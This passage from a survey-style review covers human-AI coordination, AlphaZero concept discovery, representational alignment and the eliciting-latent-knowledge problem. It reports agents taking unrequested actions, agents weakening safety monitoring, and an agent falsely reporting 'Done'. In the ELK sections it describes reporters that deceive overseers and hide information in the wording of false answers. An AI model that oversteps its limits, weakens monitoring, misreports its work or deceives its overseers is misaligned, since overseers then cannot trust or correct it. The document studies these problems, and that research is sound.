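*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, describes a benchmark of 500 scenarios that tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Removing an explicit statement of what the agent was allowed to do raised its rate of unrequested actions from 0.0% to 17.1%. The review suggests that the agent was matching the wording of the statement instead of working out the limits from the task. A simpler explanation is that the statement gave the agent information it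 needed, and under either explanation users are safer if they state the limits.

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring.

### Fewer questions than people ask

An agent that is unsure of a request could ask for clarification. People do this constantly in conversation to maintain common ground, the knowledge they know they share. In a 2024 study by Shaikh and colleagues, language models asked for clarification and confirmed understanding less often than people did at the same points in recorded dialogues. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) takes this as a sign that the models assume common ground instead of building it.

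Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) used a puzzle to study the problem in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*. A Helper sees a target pattern of four pieces. A Worker has 24 pieces, many of them similar, and cannot see the target. They have to agree by text message on which pieces to use and where to put them. Forty people each played with GPT-4.1, half as Helper and half as Worker, and solved four puzzles after a practice round. In half of the pairs, the Helper also saw snapshots of the Worker's progress.

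The researchers counted words and exact solutions. They also had another language model label each message as a presentation, a request for clarification, a repair or an acceptance. Pairs that build common ground should make fewer mistakes and need fewer words as the same pieces come up again.

Pairs with the shared view solved significantly more puzzles (χ² = 11.57, p < 0.001), but neither group became more accurate over the four rounds. In earlier experiments with pairs of people, those without a shared view talked more to compensate. In this experiment, the amount of communication did not differ significantly (p = 0.65), and the pairs without a shared view made fewer clarifications and repairs, even though they needed them more.

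The messages suggest why. When one Worker asked "is that right?", GPT-4.1 replied that it could not see the Worker's progress and moved on to the next piece. In another game, a person told it to rotate a piece by 90 degrees and had to give the same correction in the next puzzle. The people adapted more than the model did, and some began to call the pieces by the ID numbers it used.

GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and newer models may ask more questions and remember better. The study was small and compared its pairs with published results rather than with pairs of people doing the same task. People may also contribute to the problem. Poelitz and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were less willing to repair a misunderstanding when they believed they were talking to an AI.

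The condition without a shared view more closely resembles an agent working alone overnight. The person cannot see what the agent is doing, and a question nobody asked at the start may not come up until the work is finished.

### Plans that outlive their meaning

Even a request that both sides understood at first can go out of date. In a November 2026 Microsoft Research study, Lindley and colleagues draw on three settings to examine how this happens when people and agents share plans, specifications and notes over months. They call the ability to keep a workable basis for acting together "coordination continuity".

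The first was a scientific team working with biological data, where the researchers followed four people from March to June. Before an analysis, an agent asked the team structured questions one at a time, and one question drew three different answers from three members. The team then wrote its decisions into a specification for the agent. But they left out much of the discussion that had led to agreement, so the next person often received code and results without the reasons behind them. The air traffic controllers handling the flight to Miami had the same problem when they were given a new route but not told about the storm that explained it.

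The second was a machine-learning research team of seven, which relied on regular meetings to stay aligned. Between meetings, members could believe they shared a goal while understanding its priorities differently. Agents made these differences harder to notice, though they did not create them, by producing more code and analysis than any one member could follow.

The third was the researchers' own workspace, a collection of goals, specifications, agent instructions and 186 meeting transcripts. Their agents consulted the written goals first. The team often changed its thinking in meetings without updating those goals, so an agent could follow them exactly and still work toward something the team no longer wanted.

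Suppose a team writes a goal file for a meeting with engineers, and an agent uses it to prepare a presentation. A week after the meeting, the file is unchanged. The team now regards it as history, but an agent that opens it may treat it as a current goal.

Lindley and colleagues describe a cycle in which people and agents build a shared basis for action, act on it, drift apart as the work changes, and rebuild it. Drift does not always need fixing, since specialists can usefully disagree. It matters most at what Lindley and colleagues call consequential moments, when someone is about to act on a document whose status is uncertain and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to others.

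They therefore propose that a system should help users judge whether a goal still holds, instead of only retrieving it. It should record why a team made a decision and which alternatives it rejected, and make clear who must verify each result. An agent should ask questions when the answer would change what happens next. At a handoff, or before an irreversible step, the system should prompt people to confirm that the plan still applies.

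The three cases are illustrative, and nobody has tested the framework. Lindley and colleagues interviewed small groups, studied their own workspace and used AI to help analyze the data. They also cite a 2026 study in which files of background information made agents more expensive to run without generally making them more successful, which is a reason for caution about simply writing more down.

### Whether repeated updates help

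In *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) doubt that repeated exchanges between a person and an agent will reliably correct drift. Theories of team situation awareness assume that teammates gradually converge by comparing what they expected with what happened. The paper argues that repeated updating with an agent can widen a divergence instead.

They give several reasons. An agent can revise its plan faster than a person can follow, and its early choices limit what it can do later. Each intermediate result looks sensible, so the person comes to accept the direction it implies. The person's feedback then depends on what the agent has already produced, and the agent treats that feedback as confirmation. The goals may also change, which makes earlier corrections obsolete.

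Repeated updating can narrow or widen the gap between what the person wants and what the agent is doing, depending on whether feedback removes more of the gap than new work adds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each round of feedback removes 20% of the gap, while new work built on the misunderstanding adds 30%. The gap then grows by 10% per round and is 2.6 times as large after ten rounds. If better checks remove 40% per round instead, the gap shrinks to about a third of its original size over the same ten rounds.

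Lou and colleagues present no new data, and other studies offer clearer evidence that misunderstandings persist than that they grow. GPT-4.1 and its partners neither improved nor got significantly worse over four puzzles. Tang and colleagues found a problem in 52% of sessions that followed a problem session in the same project, compared with 34% of other sessions. This could mean that misunderstandings carry over, or only that some projects are harder.

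People usually reply that checkpoints and shared records can contain the divergence. Lou and colleagues partly agree, and recommend that an agent get fresh approval before it extends a plan beyond the original task, commits resources irreversibly or delegates work to other systems. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a proposal for managing teams that use AI, would also give every AI output a named human owner and let an agent work more independently only after it meets set criteria. Nobody has tested the proposal in the field.

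Some indirect evidence supports checkpoints. In the benchmark of unrequested actions, agents took fewer such actions in software that asks before continuing than in software that lets them proceed. But those tasks were short, and pausing to ask takes a lot of time when a job has hundreds of steps. Bara also points out that a report an agent writes in seconds can take hours to check, and that people find those hours harder to justify as the agent improves.

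The usefulness of a checkpoint also depends on what evidence the person looks at. Someone who approves the next stage based on the agent's summary may be approving a false claim, and if the summary is stored in a shared record, the next agent receives that claim too. The user whose agent had reported "Done" found the mistake by opening the proposed change itself, which still showed the old conflicts.

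## AlphaZero: teaching grandmasters concepts that people lacked

Coding agents report their work in words that developers know, but Google DeepMind's AlphaZero outputs only moves and estimates of who is winning, without reasons. It learned chess entirely by playing against itself, and it plays better than any person. If it has found ideas that people never had, there may be no words for them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find such ideas inside the program and teach them to four of the world's best players (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*).

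Schut and colleagues begin with two overlapping sets. H contains everything people know and can represent about chess, and M contains everything the machine represents. The overlap is substantial. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) had already found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and AlphaZero's internal representations. Some concepts belong only to people, but Schut and colleagues were looking for the ones that belong only to the machine, which they write as M − H. Their best-known example comes from Go. In 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, surprised commentators and its opponent, Lee Sedol, with the 37th move of their second game.

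A program could have the same ideas as a grandmaster and win by calculating further ahead, so AlphaZero's strength doesn't prove that M − H contains anything. Researchers can easily miss machine-only concepts because they usually start with a human concept, such as king safety, and look for it in the network.

### Finding a concept without a name

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and evaluates positions, with a search through possible continuations of the game. The search produces one preferred line of play and many inferior ones. For each position in a line, every layer of the network computes a list of numbers called activations. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in these activations, called a concept vector, and looked for directions that separate the preferred line from the inferior ones.

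Let z⁺ be the activations at one step of the preferred line and z⁻ the activations at the same step of an inferior line. The method looks for a list of weights v such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. For plans that work by preventing something, the researchers reversed the inequality. Many lists of weights can satisfy these conditions, so the method chooses the one with the smallest L1 norm, which is the sum of the weights with any minus signs removed. This tends to set most weights to zero and keep only the activations that matter.

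Suppose a layer has three activations. At one step, the preferred line's activations exceed the inferior line's by 2, 1 and 0, and at the next step by 2, 0 and 1. Suppose also that the weighted difference must be at least 1 at each step, since otherwise weights of zero would satisfy every condition. The weights (0, 1, 1) work and have an L1 norm of 2. The weights (½, 0, 0) also work, but their norm is only ½, so the method selects them and ties the concept to the first activation. Schut and colleagues searched two layers with 16,384 activations each.

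Many of the resulting vectors describe familiar ideas or fit only one position, so the researchers filtered them. They first tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn each concept from examples. This version agreed with the finished program on the best move in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained it on some positions that illustrated the concept and tested it on others. Another copy, trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games for comparison, learned much less. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

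The test also helps rule out the explanation that AlphaZero merely calculates further ahead. It compared the moves the two networks preferred without any search, so the student network could improve only by learning to recognize something in the position.

The other filter was for novelty. The researchers ran AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network and recorded the main directions in which the activations varied for each. They tried to rebuild each concept vector from each set of directions, and kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games gave the closer match however many they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates would survive both filters.

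"Novel" here means that a pattern fits AlphaZero's games better than human games. The filter could count a plan as new when grandmasters know it well but rarely get the chance to play it, so the players' own reactions are an important check.

### A queen that leaves the attack

In one of the positions, White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened black king on f8. Most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead plays Qc1, a quiet move that starts to regroup White's pieces on the other side of the board. This eases the pressure on the king and gives Black time to improve its position, but according to Schut and colleagues, it begins the only plan that keeps White's advantage. They describe the concept roughly as maneuvering pieces across the whole board, but warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

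Another position shows more clearly how a small difference can matter. A grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, provoking Black to attack it by advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The detour takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance exposes Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up its queen, usually valued at nine points, for a knight and a bishop, together worth six, and still have the better position. If the pawn had not advanced, the same sacrifice would lose.

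The grandmaster could see everything on the board, so missing information can't explain the move. Schut and colleagues suggest that people learn which concepts usually matter in a type of position and look mainly for those. AlphaZero puts less weight on the value of the pieces and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. If they are right, the player and the program share most of the individual ideas, such as provoking a weakness or sacrificing a piece, but differ in when they apply them and how they combine them.

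### The test with four grandmasters

All four grandmasters had held a world championship title. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts in words or told the grandmasters which one a puzzle illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

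| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | 22 |

All four grandmasters improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. If scores on each of the ten concepts where they changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, at least eight would have risen about one time in 18, so the result is encouraging but could be luck.

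Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. But that standard error is too small to fit their own counts. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles, so the standard error must be at least 0.32. Even this minimum assumes that the concepts are independent, although each player studied several of them.

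The larger problem is that the study had no control group. The new puzzles may have been easier, although the researchers assigned puzzles to the two rounds at random. The players may also have learned only to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think it less likely for champions, who routinely look for unobvious moves. Between the two rounds, a control group could have studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, as the comparison network did in its training. The researchers call the study a proof of concept.

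The grandmasters' comments support the claim that the ideas were unfamiliar. They called some moves "something new" and "not natural", and one said an idea was hard to spot even after seeing the solution. Their results also show how demanding the method would be for an ordinary operator. The grandmasters were among the best players alive and spent a long time on each puzzle, but they still missed more than half of AlphaZero's moves afterwards.

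The study shows a way to test understanding when neither side can define a concept. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a similar test, in which the person predicts how the machine's concept applies to new examples. AlphaZero could not hold a conversation, but the paper adds that a language model could teach the concept through one, giving examples and making up quizzes to find gaps in the person's understanding.

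People can also learn from a superhuman program without anyone extracting its concepts. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study showing that human Go players improved after superhuman programs appeared, as they broke away from traditional strategies. It also notes that some models can now explain their moves in English. These explanations are much easier to study than a set of puzzles, but they may not describe what produced the moves.

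### How researchers compare two representations

If stronger systems come to represent the world as people do, people will have fewer new concepts to learn from them. To test whether they do, researchers need a way to compare a person's representations with a network's, or those of two networks with different numbers of activations. In representational similarity analysis, researchers measure how far apart each system places every pair of items from the same set, then calculate the correlation between the two lists of distances.

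Suppose a person rates how different a robin, a penguin and an airliner are from one another, and researchers measure the distances between the activations that each item produces in two networks:

| Pair | Person | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin and penguin | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Robin and airliner | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Penguin and airliner | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Correlation with the person | | 1.0 | −0.5 |

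Network A matches the person perfectly, even though its distances differ numerically, because it also places the two birds close together and the airliner far from both. Network B places the robin closer to the airliner, perhaps because both fly. Both networks could label all three pictures correctly, so an accuracy test would not reveal the difference.

Real comparisons use many more items. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) used 1,854 images, which make about 1.7 million pairs. The distances in different vision models typically correlated with one another at only 0.2 to 0.5. These distances became much more similar after the researchers adjusted each model to predict which of three images people would pick as the odd one out.

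A high score applies only to the items tested. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that two representations can have the same structure on one set of inputs and differ on another. Network A could match the person on these three items and still put a bat in the wrong place. This is a serious limitation for a handoff, because researchers are most likely to leave out the unusual cases that cause trouble.

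### Evidence that deeper layers drift away from human concepts

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, argue that playing well leads a network away from human concepts. They studied a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that plays chess at grandmaster level without search. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect six human concepts from its activations. One was the knight outpost, a well-supported square where a knight is hard to drive away. In the early layers, the best probes were right about 80% to 85% of the time. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50% and 65%.

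The researchers also tested the probes on 240 positions from Chess960, a version of chess that shuffles the pieces' starting squares so that memorized openings are useless. Probes trained on ordinary chess did worse there. With the best method, accuracy fell from 84% to 72% for knight outposts and from 77% to 73% for control of the center. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorized patterns instead of general concepts. But some of the drop may come from the probes, since they also learned from ordinary positions.

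The drift across layers might also occur because late layers have to produce a move. Once the network has used the knight's position to choose one, it may no longer need to keep that information in a form a simple probe can read. The study also compared layers within one network rather than a weak network with a strong one, so it can't show that networks become less human as they get better at chess.

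Other chess networks don't show the same pattern. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) tracked how strongly a network's preferred moves favored human-defined concepts at each layer. These preferences fluctuated in the early layers and became steady in the middle ones. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) found that Maia-3, a network trained to imitate human players, used deeper layers when imitating stronger players. The paper compares this with the finding that stronger human players plan further ahead. These studies measured different things, so they don't rule out the drift, but they suggest that depth alone does not make a representation alien.

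### Evidence that capable models converge

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, they converge on a shared representation of the world, even if they have different designs or learn from different kinds of data. Their reasoning is that pictures and text both record the same reality. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", but adds that researchers don't agree on what the models are converging toward.

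They also disagree about how much of the convergence is real. Large models can get high similarity scores by chance, and researchers often compare many layers and keep the best match, which raises the scores further. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected for this by shuffling the items, so that one model's robin might be paired with the other's airliner, and measuring how much similarity remained. After the correction, according to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the growth in overall similarity with model size largely disappeared. Agreement about which items are each other's nearest neighbors still grew. In the example above, the robin's nearest neighbor is the penguin for both the person and network A, whatever the exact distances.

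Two papers from October 2026 complicate this conclusion. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that the correction itself can remove the growth in overall similarity when researchers apply it to the best match among many layers, so wider convergence remains an open question. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models agree strongly in their overall layout and less in local neighborhoods, which is nearly the reverse of the earlier finding, although the models, items and measures differed.

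Some of the similarity between language models must come from their common design rather than from learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained models, with random weights, were more similar to one another (0.864) than trained ones were (0.612). The trained models were similar mainly in the layers that process the input, not in the later steps that turn it into a decision. This fits the chess drift quite well. Systems may start with similar descriptions of a situation and then use them differently.

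### Whether they converge on people

Even if models converge on one another, they could still move away from people. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review, predicts that if brains share the representation that models are approaching, larger models should match brain activity more closely.

*Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) found that larger language models came closer to people's ratings of meaning on most dimensions, but not on emotion or animacy (whether something seems alive). In comparisons with brain activity, model size made no difference for emotion or causality. Text may convey times and places well but give a poorer idea of how fear feels or why one event leads to another. An operator might therefore understand a model's account of where a patient was but misread its account of why the patient collapsed.

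Models' behavior shows a similar trend. *CogGym* (2026) compared models' answers with those of people in psychology experiments. Among models with downloadable weights, larger ones predicted people's answers better, with a correlation of 0.81 between size and fit for experiments that used text. In 94% of the experiments, however, a model matched people less well than two halves of the participants matched each other. Models were generally less like people on physical reasoning, which matters for cars and aircraft.

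*Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which older vision models that were better at recognizing objects often matched human judgments less well. Whether greater capability brings a closer match seems to depend on what the system learns from. Language models learn from human writing, while AlphaZero learned only from its own games.

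The findings about language models and AlphaZero are compatible, because machines can share more concepts with people while also gaining more concepts that people lack. A medical system could learn every category that doctors use and also discover a pattern in blood tests that no doctor has noticed. Similarity scores averaged over ordinary cases would rise, but doctors still could not follow the system's reasoning about the patients for whom it had the most to add.

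### An interface in human symbols

Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) made one of the two main proposals for a shared vocabulary in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*. They would let a system reason internally in any form but require it to explain itself and take advice in symbols that people already use. They consider it a poor way to design the future if people have to learn the machine's representations instead. The other alternative they see is for the two sides to exchange raw data, such as highlighted images and recorded movements, but they argue that this would be far too much work for people to interpret when a task involves a long series of decisions.

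Their group built a system that explains plans this way. The user lists concepts and gives examples of situations where each one does and does not apply, and the system trains a classifier to recognize each concept. When the user asks why the machine chose one plan over another, the system tests the machine's decision-making model on many situations, without looking inside it, and finds a simple rule, stated in the user's concepts, that accounts for the choice.

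Suppose a delivery robot takes a long route around a building, and its operator asks why it did not use the short corridor. The system might find that the robot's model never allows a move into that corridor when the "wet floor" classifier is positive. It can answer that the robot may enter the corridor only if the floor is dry. It also estimates how uncertain this answer is, because the classifier makes mistakes and the rule is based on a limited number of trials. If no combination of the operator's concepts explains the choice, the system reports that its vocabulary is incomplete, and the operator can add a concept.

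Advice can also go from a person to an AI. In another of the group's systems, a person training a game-playing agent labels the objects that matter, and an object detector converts those labels into regions of the image. This lets the person give advice about objects to an agent that processes pixels, without either having to learn the other's representation.

This approach is weak because the explanation comes from a simplified model of the machine, built afterwards. The rule "the corridor must be dry" could predict the robot's behavior in every trial even if the robot was actually responding to reflections on the floor. The operator would then be surprised when the robot refused to cross dry, polished marble. Kambhampati and colleagues also recognize that human vocabulary may be insufficient for a superhuman system. They suggest that the system should then teach people new concepts, as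 tutoring software does.

### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and machines should develop new words, both for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that machines get slightly wrong. Kim also worked on the AlphaZero study. A familiar word can mislead by suggesting that the machine's concept is the same as ours. For example, researchers once found a single activation that tracked whether a text was positive or negative and called it the "sentiment neuron". An invented name would remind them that they still had to find out where the machine's concept differs from the human one.

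They tested the idea on Gemma, a small Google language model. A language model stores each word in its vocabulary as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers added a new word and trained only its embedding, using pairs of better and worse responses, so the model behaves exactly as before unless someone uses the word.

Two of the new words were used to communicate human concepts to Gemma. One replaced "ensure" in instructions such as "ensure that the response is at least 600 words". Gemma never met the length requirements with the ordinary word but often did with the new one. The other was used to request variety. When Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always chose 5 or 7, so it had only about a 20% chance of finding the right number even after 100 guesses, compared with 69% after ten random guesses. With the new word, Gemma's guesses became much more varied.

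Only one word carried a concept from the machine to people, the direction that matters most for understanding a machine. Gemma scored its own responses, and the researchers trained a word to mean "good" by Gemma's standards. Gemma gave responses that were "extremely" good in this sense an average score of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not" good ones. Gemma refused when asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good, which fits with how often it gave refusals its lowest scores. The difference in average scores is small, and the researchers had to read the responses to work out what the word meant, just as the grandmasters had to study AlphaZero's moves to work out its concepts.

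A later paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), asked the model what a new word means. The researchers had trained one word to produce wrong answers, and the model's description of it mentioned incorrect answers, but not every question produced a useful description. A description also needs testing, for instance by checking whether someone who has read it can predict the model's responses.

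Hewitt and colleagues think that long descriptions made of existing words might be able to stand in for new words, but would be too cumbersome. Someone without the word "house" could describe one each time, but could not easily form "houseboat" or "courthouse". They also reject the view that larger models will close the gap without help. They think the gap narrowed while machines were approaching human ability and will probably widen as machines surpass it. The evidence on convergence doesn't settle this, because it comes mostly from tasks that people can already do.

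### Which vocabulary an operator needs

Schut and colleagues compared the concept vector for the bishop maneuver with those of known human concepts and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. An interface in human symbols could report those links in terms a player would understand immediately. But many other plans also gain space, so the player would not know from the report to provoke the pawn first. A new word could refer to this concept alone, but it would mean nothing to the player until they had studied examples.

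Human symbols are therefore the better choice when an operator has to act soon and people can already express the missing fact. This was true of the accidents. "The stall warning is unavailable" and "the launchers will fire automatically" need no new concepts. New words make more sense when the same people work with a system for years, a machine concept keeps coming up, and a familiar word for it has proved misleading. The proposals also overlap, since Kambhampati and colleagues expect their list of symbols to grow.

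Neither proposal guarantees a faithful report. Hewitt and colleagues say that new words do not solve that problem, and they judge a word by whether people can use it to communicate something useful. Other researchers have tried to translate activations directly into sentences, without a shared vocabulary. A fairer test of new words would give two groups of operators the same examples of a machine concept, teach only one group a word for it, and compare how well they predict the machine's behavior in unfamiliar cases. The AlphaZero study had no such comparison, so it suggests that experts can learn a machine's concept without a name for it, but does not show whether a name would have helped.

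## Eliciting latent knowledge: training an AI to report what it knows

An AI that shares a vocabulary with its operator can still use it to give false reports. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) asks how people could train an AI to report what it knows when they can't check its answers. An AI knows a fact, in this sense, if its internal model contains the fact and its predictions depend on that fact. The knowledge is latent if the AI doesn't state it. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit that published the 2021 report, limits the problem to "straightforward" questions, which have an unambiguous answer that the AI already knows.

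### The diamond in the vault

The report describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, takes the current camera footage and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the cameras will show afterwards. The AI then searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people.

Suppose a thief is about to break in. One plan locks the door in time. Another lets the thief take the diamond and leave a photograph of it in front of the camera. The predicted footage shows a diamond in both cases, so people watching it would approve either plan. But to predict the footage correctly, the predictor had to infer that the photograph would be there, so the information people need is somewhere in its activations.

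To extract this latent knowledge, Christiano and colleagues add a reporter, a second network that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People write down the right answers for cases they can judge confidently from the footage, and train the reporter until its answers match. They then rely on the reporter in cases they can't judge.

### Two reporters with the same training score

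This training could produce a translator, which finds the part of the predictor's model that represents the diamond and converts it into an answer. It could also produce a human simulator, which works out what the footage will show and predicts what a person watching it would believe.

| What happens | What the cameras show | Translator | Human simulator | Label people give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
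| The diamond stays in place | A diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it | An empty stand | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and leaves a crooked photograph | An obvious photograph | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the footage perfectly | A diamond | **No** | **Yes** | Yes |

The first three cases can't distinguish the translator from the human simulator, because both match every label. Adding the fourth would make training favor the simulator, because people would label it wrongly. If 1,000 training cases included five undetected thefts, the translator would match 995 labels and the simulator all 1,000. Leaving out every doubtful case would only restore the tie, and the outcome would then depend on other factors, such as which reporter is easier for a network to learn.

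Asking the reporter whether it is honest doesn't help either. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* includes an imaginary conversation in which a person asks a language model whether it is now completely honest. The model answers yes because that is what the person is most likely to believe, but an honest model would also answer yes.

The operator therefore can't tell whether the reporter's "yes" means that the diamond is there or that a person watching the footage would think so. The crew of the Vincennes had a similar problem with track number 4474, but investigators could later look up which aircraft had the number. Nobody has such a record of what a reporter's answers mean.

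### When the AI's model contains no diamond

The predictor may not represent the vault in terms of objects at all, in which case the translator may have nothing to translate. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between the AI's model of the world and a person's. Researchers call this problem ontology identification. An ontology is the set of things a model of the world includes, such as diamonds, doors and thieves.

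If the predictor tracks individual atoms, the translator needs a rule for which arrangements of atoms count as "the diamond is in the vault". One rule might require the original carbon atoms to be there, and another might accept any diamond of the right size on the stand. If nobody swapped the stone in any training case, both rules would give the right answer throughout training. If a thief later replaced it with a synthetic diamond of the same size, a translator using the first rule would report a theft and one using the second would not. The second translator would be wrong even though it accurately translated something in the predictor's model and did not tailor its answer to please people.

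When the predictor's model of the world is unfamiliar to people, the translator is also harder to learn, but the simulator is not. The simulator needs only the predicted footage, which the predictor produces anyway, and a model of how people judge footage. Schut and colleagues' work on AlphaZero suggests that a more capable system may have more concepts that people lack. If so, translation could become harder just as people come to depend on it.

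A skeptic could object that there may be no fact about what such a system believes. Restricting the translator to straightforward questions avoids part of this difficulty. It must not say the diamond is still there when a thief has taken it, but it doesn't have to settle whether a diamond is still the same one after somebody has replaced its atoms one by one.

### Proposed solutions and their counterexamples

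Christiano and colleagues develop solutions through a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker then describes a conceivable AI for which that training would produce a human simulator, or another reporter that gives false answers. Several of the report's proposals failed in this way:

| Proposal | Why it might favor the translator | Counterexample |
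|---|---|---|
| Let a person control the vault and label what really happened | The operator knows about some tricks that the cameras miss, so a simulator of someone who only watches the footage gets these cases wrong | The reporter simulates the best-informed person instead, and fails only on tricks that no person could carry out or understand |
| Use AI assistants to help people understand harder cases | People can label more cases correctly | The predictor learns facts faster than people can discover them, even with help |
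| Penalize complicated reporters | Simulating a person seems complicated | Translating from a strange enough model is more complicated still |
| Penalize slow reporters | Simulating a person's reasoning takes many steps | In a large enough model, translation takes longer |
| Reward answers that help another AI, which lacks the footage, make predictions | True answers are more useful than a deceived person's beliefs | The reporter hides useful information in the wording of false answers |

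The last counterexample resembles the private codes of Hanabi agents. The second AI could learn that "Yes, it is there" means the diamond is safe and "Yes, the diamond is there" means it is gone. Its predictions would improve, but people would take both answers to mean the diamond is safe.

The penalty for complexity selects the translator only if the translator's simplest program is shorter than the human simulator's. The length of the human simulator depends mainly on how people think, while the length of the translator also depends on the predictor's model, which has no obvious size limit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the human simulator's length is 100, while the translator's rises from 20 for a small predictor to 300 for a large one. The penalty would then work on the small system and fail on the large one, so successful tests on small systems would give false reassurance.

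The builder could reply that h can grow too. If assistants help people label difficult cases, the simulator has to imitate people who have learned a great deal, which may be harder than translating. Neither side can settle this by argument alone, because nobody knows how long the two programs would be for a real system.

The Alignment Research Center found a counterexample to every strategy it had thought of. It then invited proposals from the public and received 197. It awarded prizes for 32 of them in 2022, but none solved the problem.

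### Whether the worst case will happen

A counterexample shows only that a method could fail. The Alignment Research Center says that such situations "may or may not come up in practice". There is a reasonable case for optimism, because a predictor that forecasts thefts already has to compute where the diamond is, and reading out that result may be easier than building a model of a fooled person. Researchers could therefore test ordinary methods on real networks before assuming they will fail.

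If a reporter had learned to simulate people, its answers would look right in every case that people can check. To test for this failure, researchers need cases where they know the answer but can treat it as unknown during training. Language models offer many such cases, because researchers can deliberately make a model give wrong answers and then try to recover the right ones from its activations.

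### Probes for truth

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a project page from the nonprofit AI research group EleutherAI, notes that people most often investigate what a model knows by asking it in some form. But a language model learns first of all to produce likely text, so its answers may not reflect what it knows. In the extreme case, according to *Article review discovering latent knowledge Burns Ye et al*, a model could say in Danish that it doesn't speak Danish. A truth probe instead uses the model's activations to estimate whether the model represents a statement as true.

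Collin Burns and colleagues, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), found a way to train such a probe without telling it which statements are true. This matters because a probe that never receives human labels has no labels to imitate. They turned each question into a pair of opposite statements, such as "Paris is in France: yes" and "Paris is in France: no". The probe gives the first a probability p⁺ of being true and the second a probability p⁻. Training reduces

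loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term penalizes inconsistency, since the two probabilities should add up to 1. The second penalizes indecision, since one of them should be near zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Answering 0.5 to everything is consistent but gives a loss of 0.25. A probe that swaps truth and falsehood throughout has the same loss as a correct one, so researchers need further information to decide which end of the scale means "true".

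Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probes were on average 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. They also stayed accurate when the prompt encouraged wrong answers. This was early evidence that a model can represent an answer it does not give.

But properties other than truth also pass this test. A person who believes a statement usually disbelieves its opposite, so "what people would believe" is consistent and decisive too. In 2023 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that arbitrary features can minimize the loss. When they added the opinion of a fictional character, Alice, to the texts the model read, the probe often learned to detect Alice's opinion instead of the right answer.

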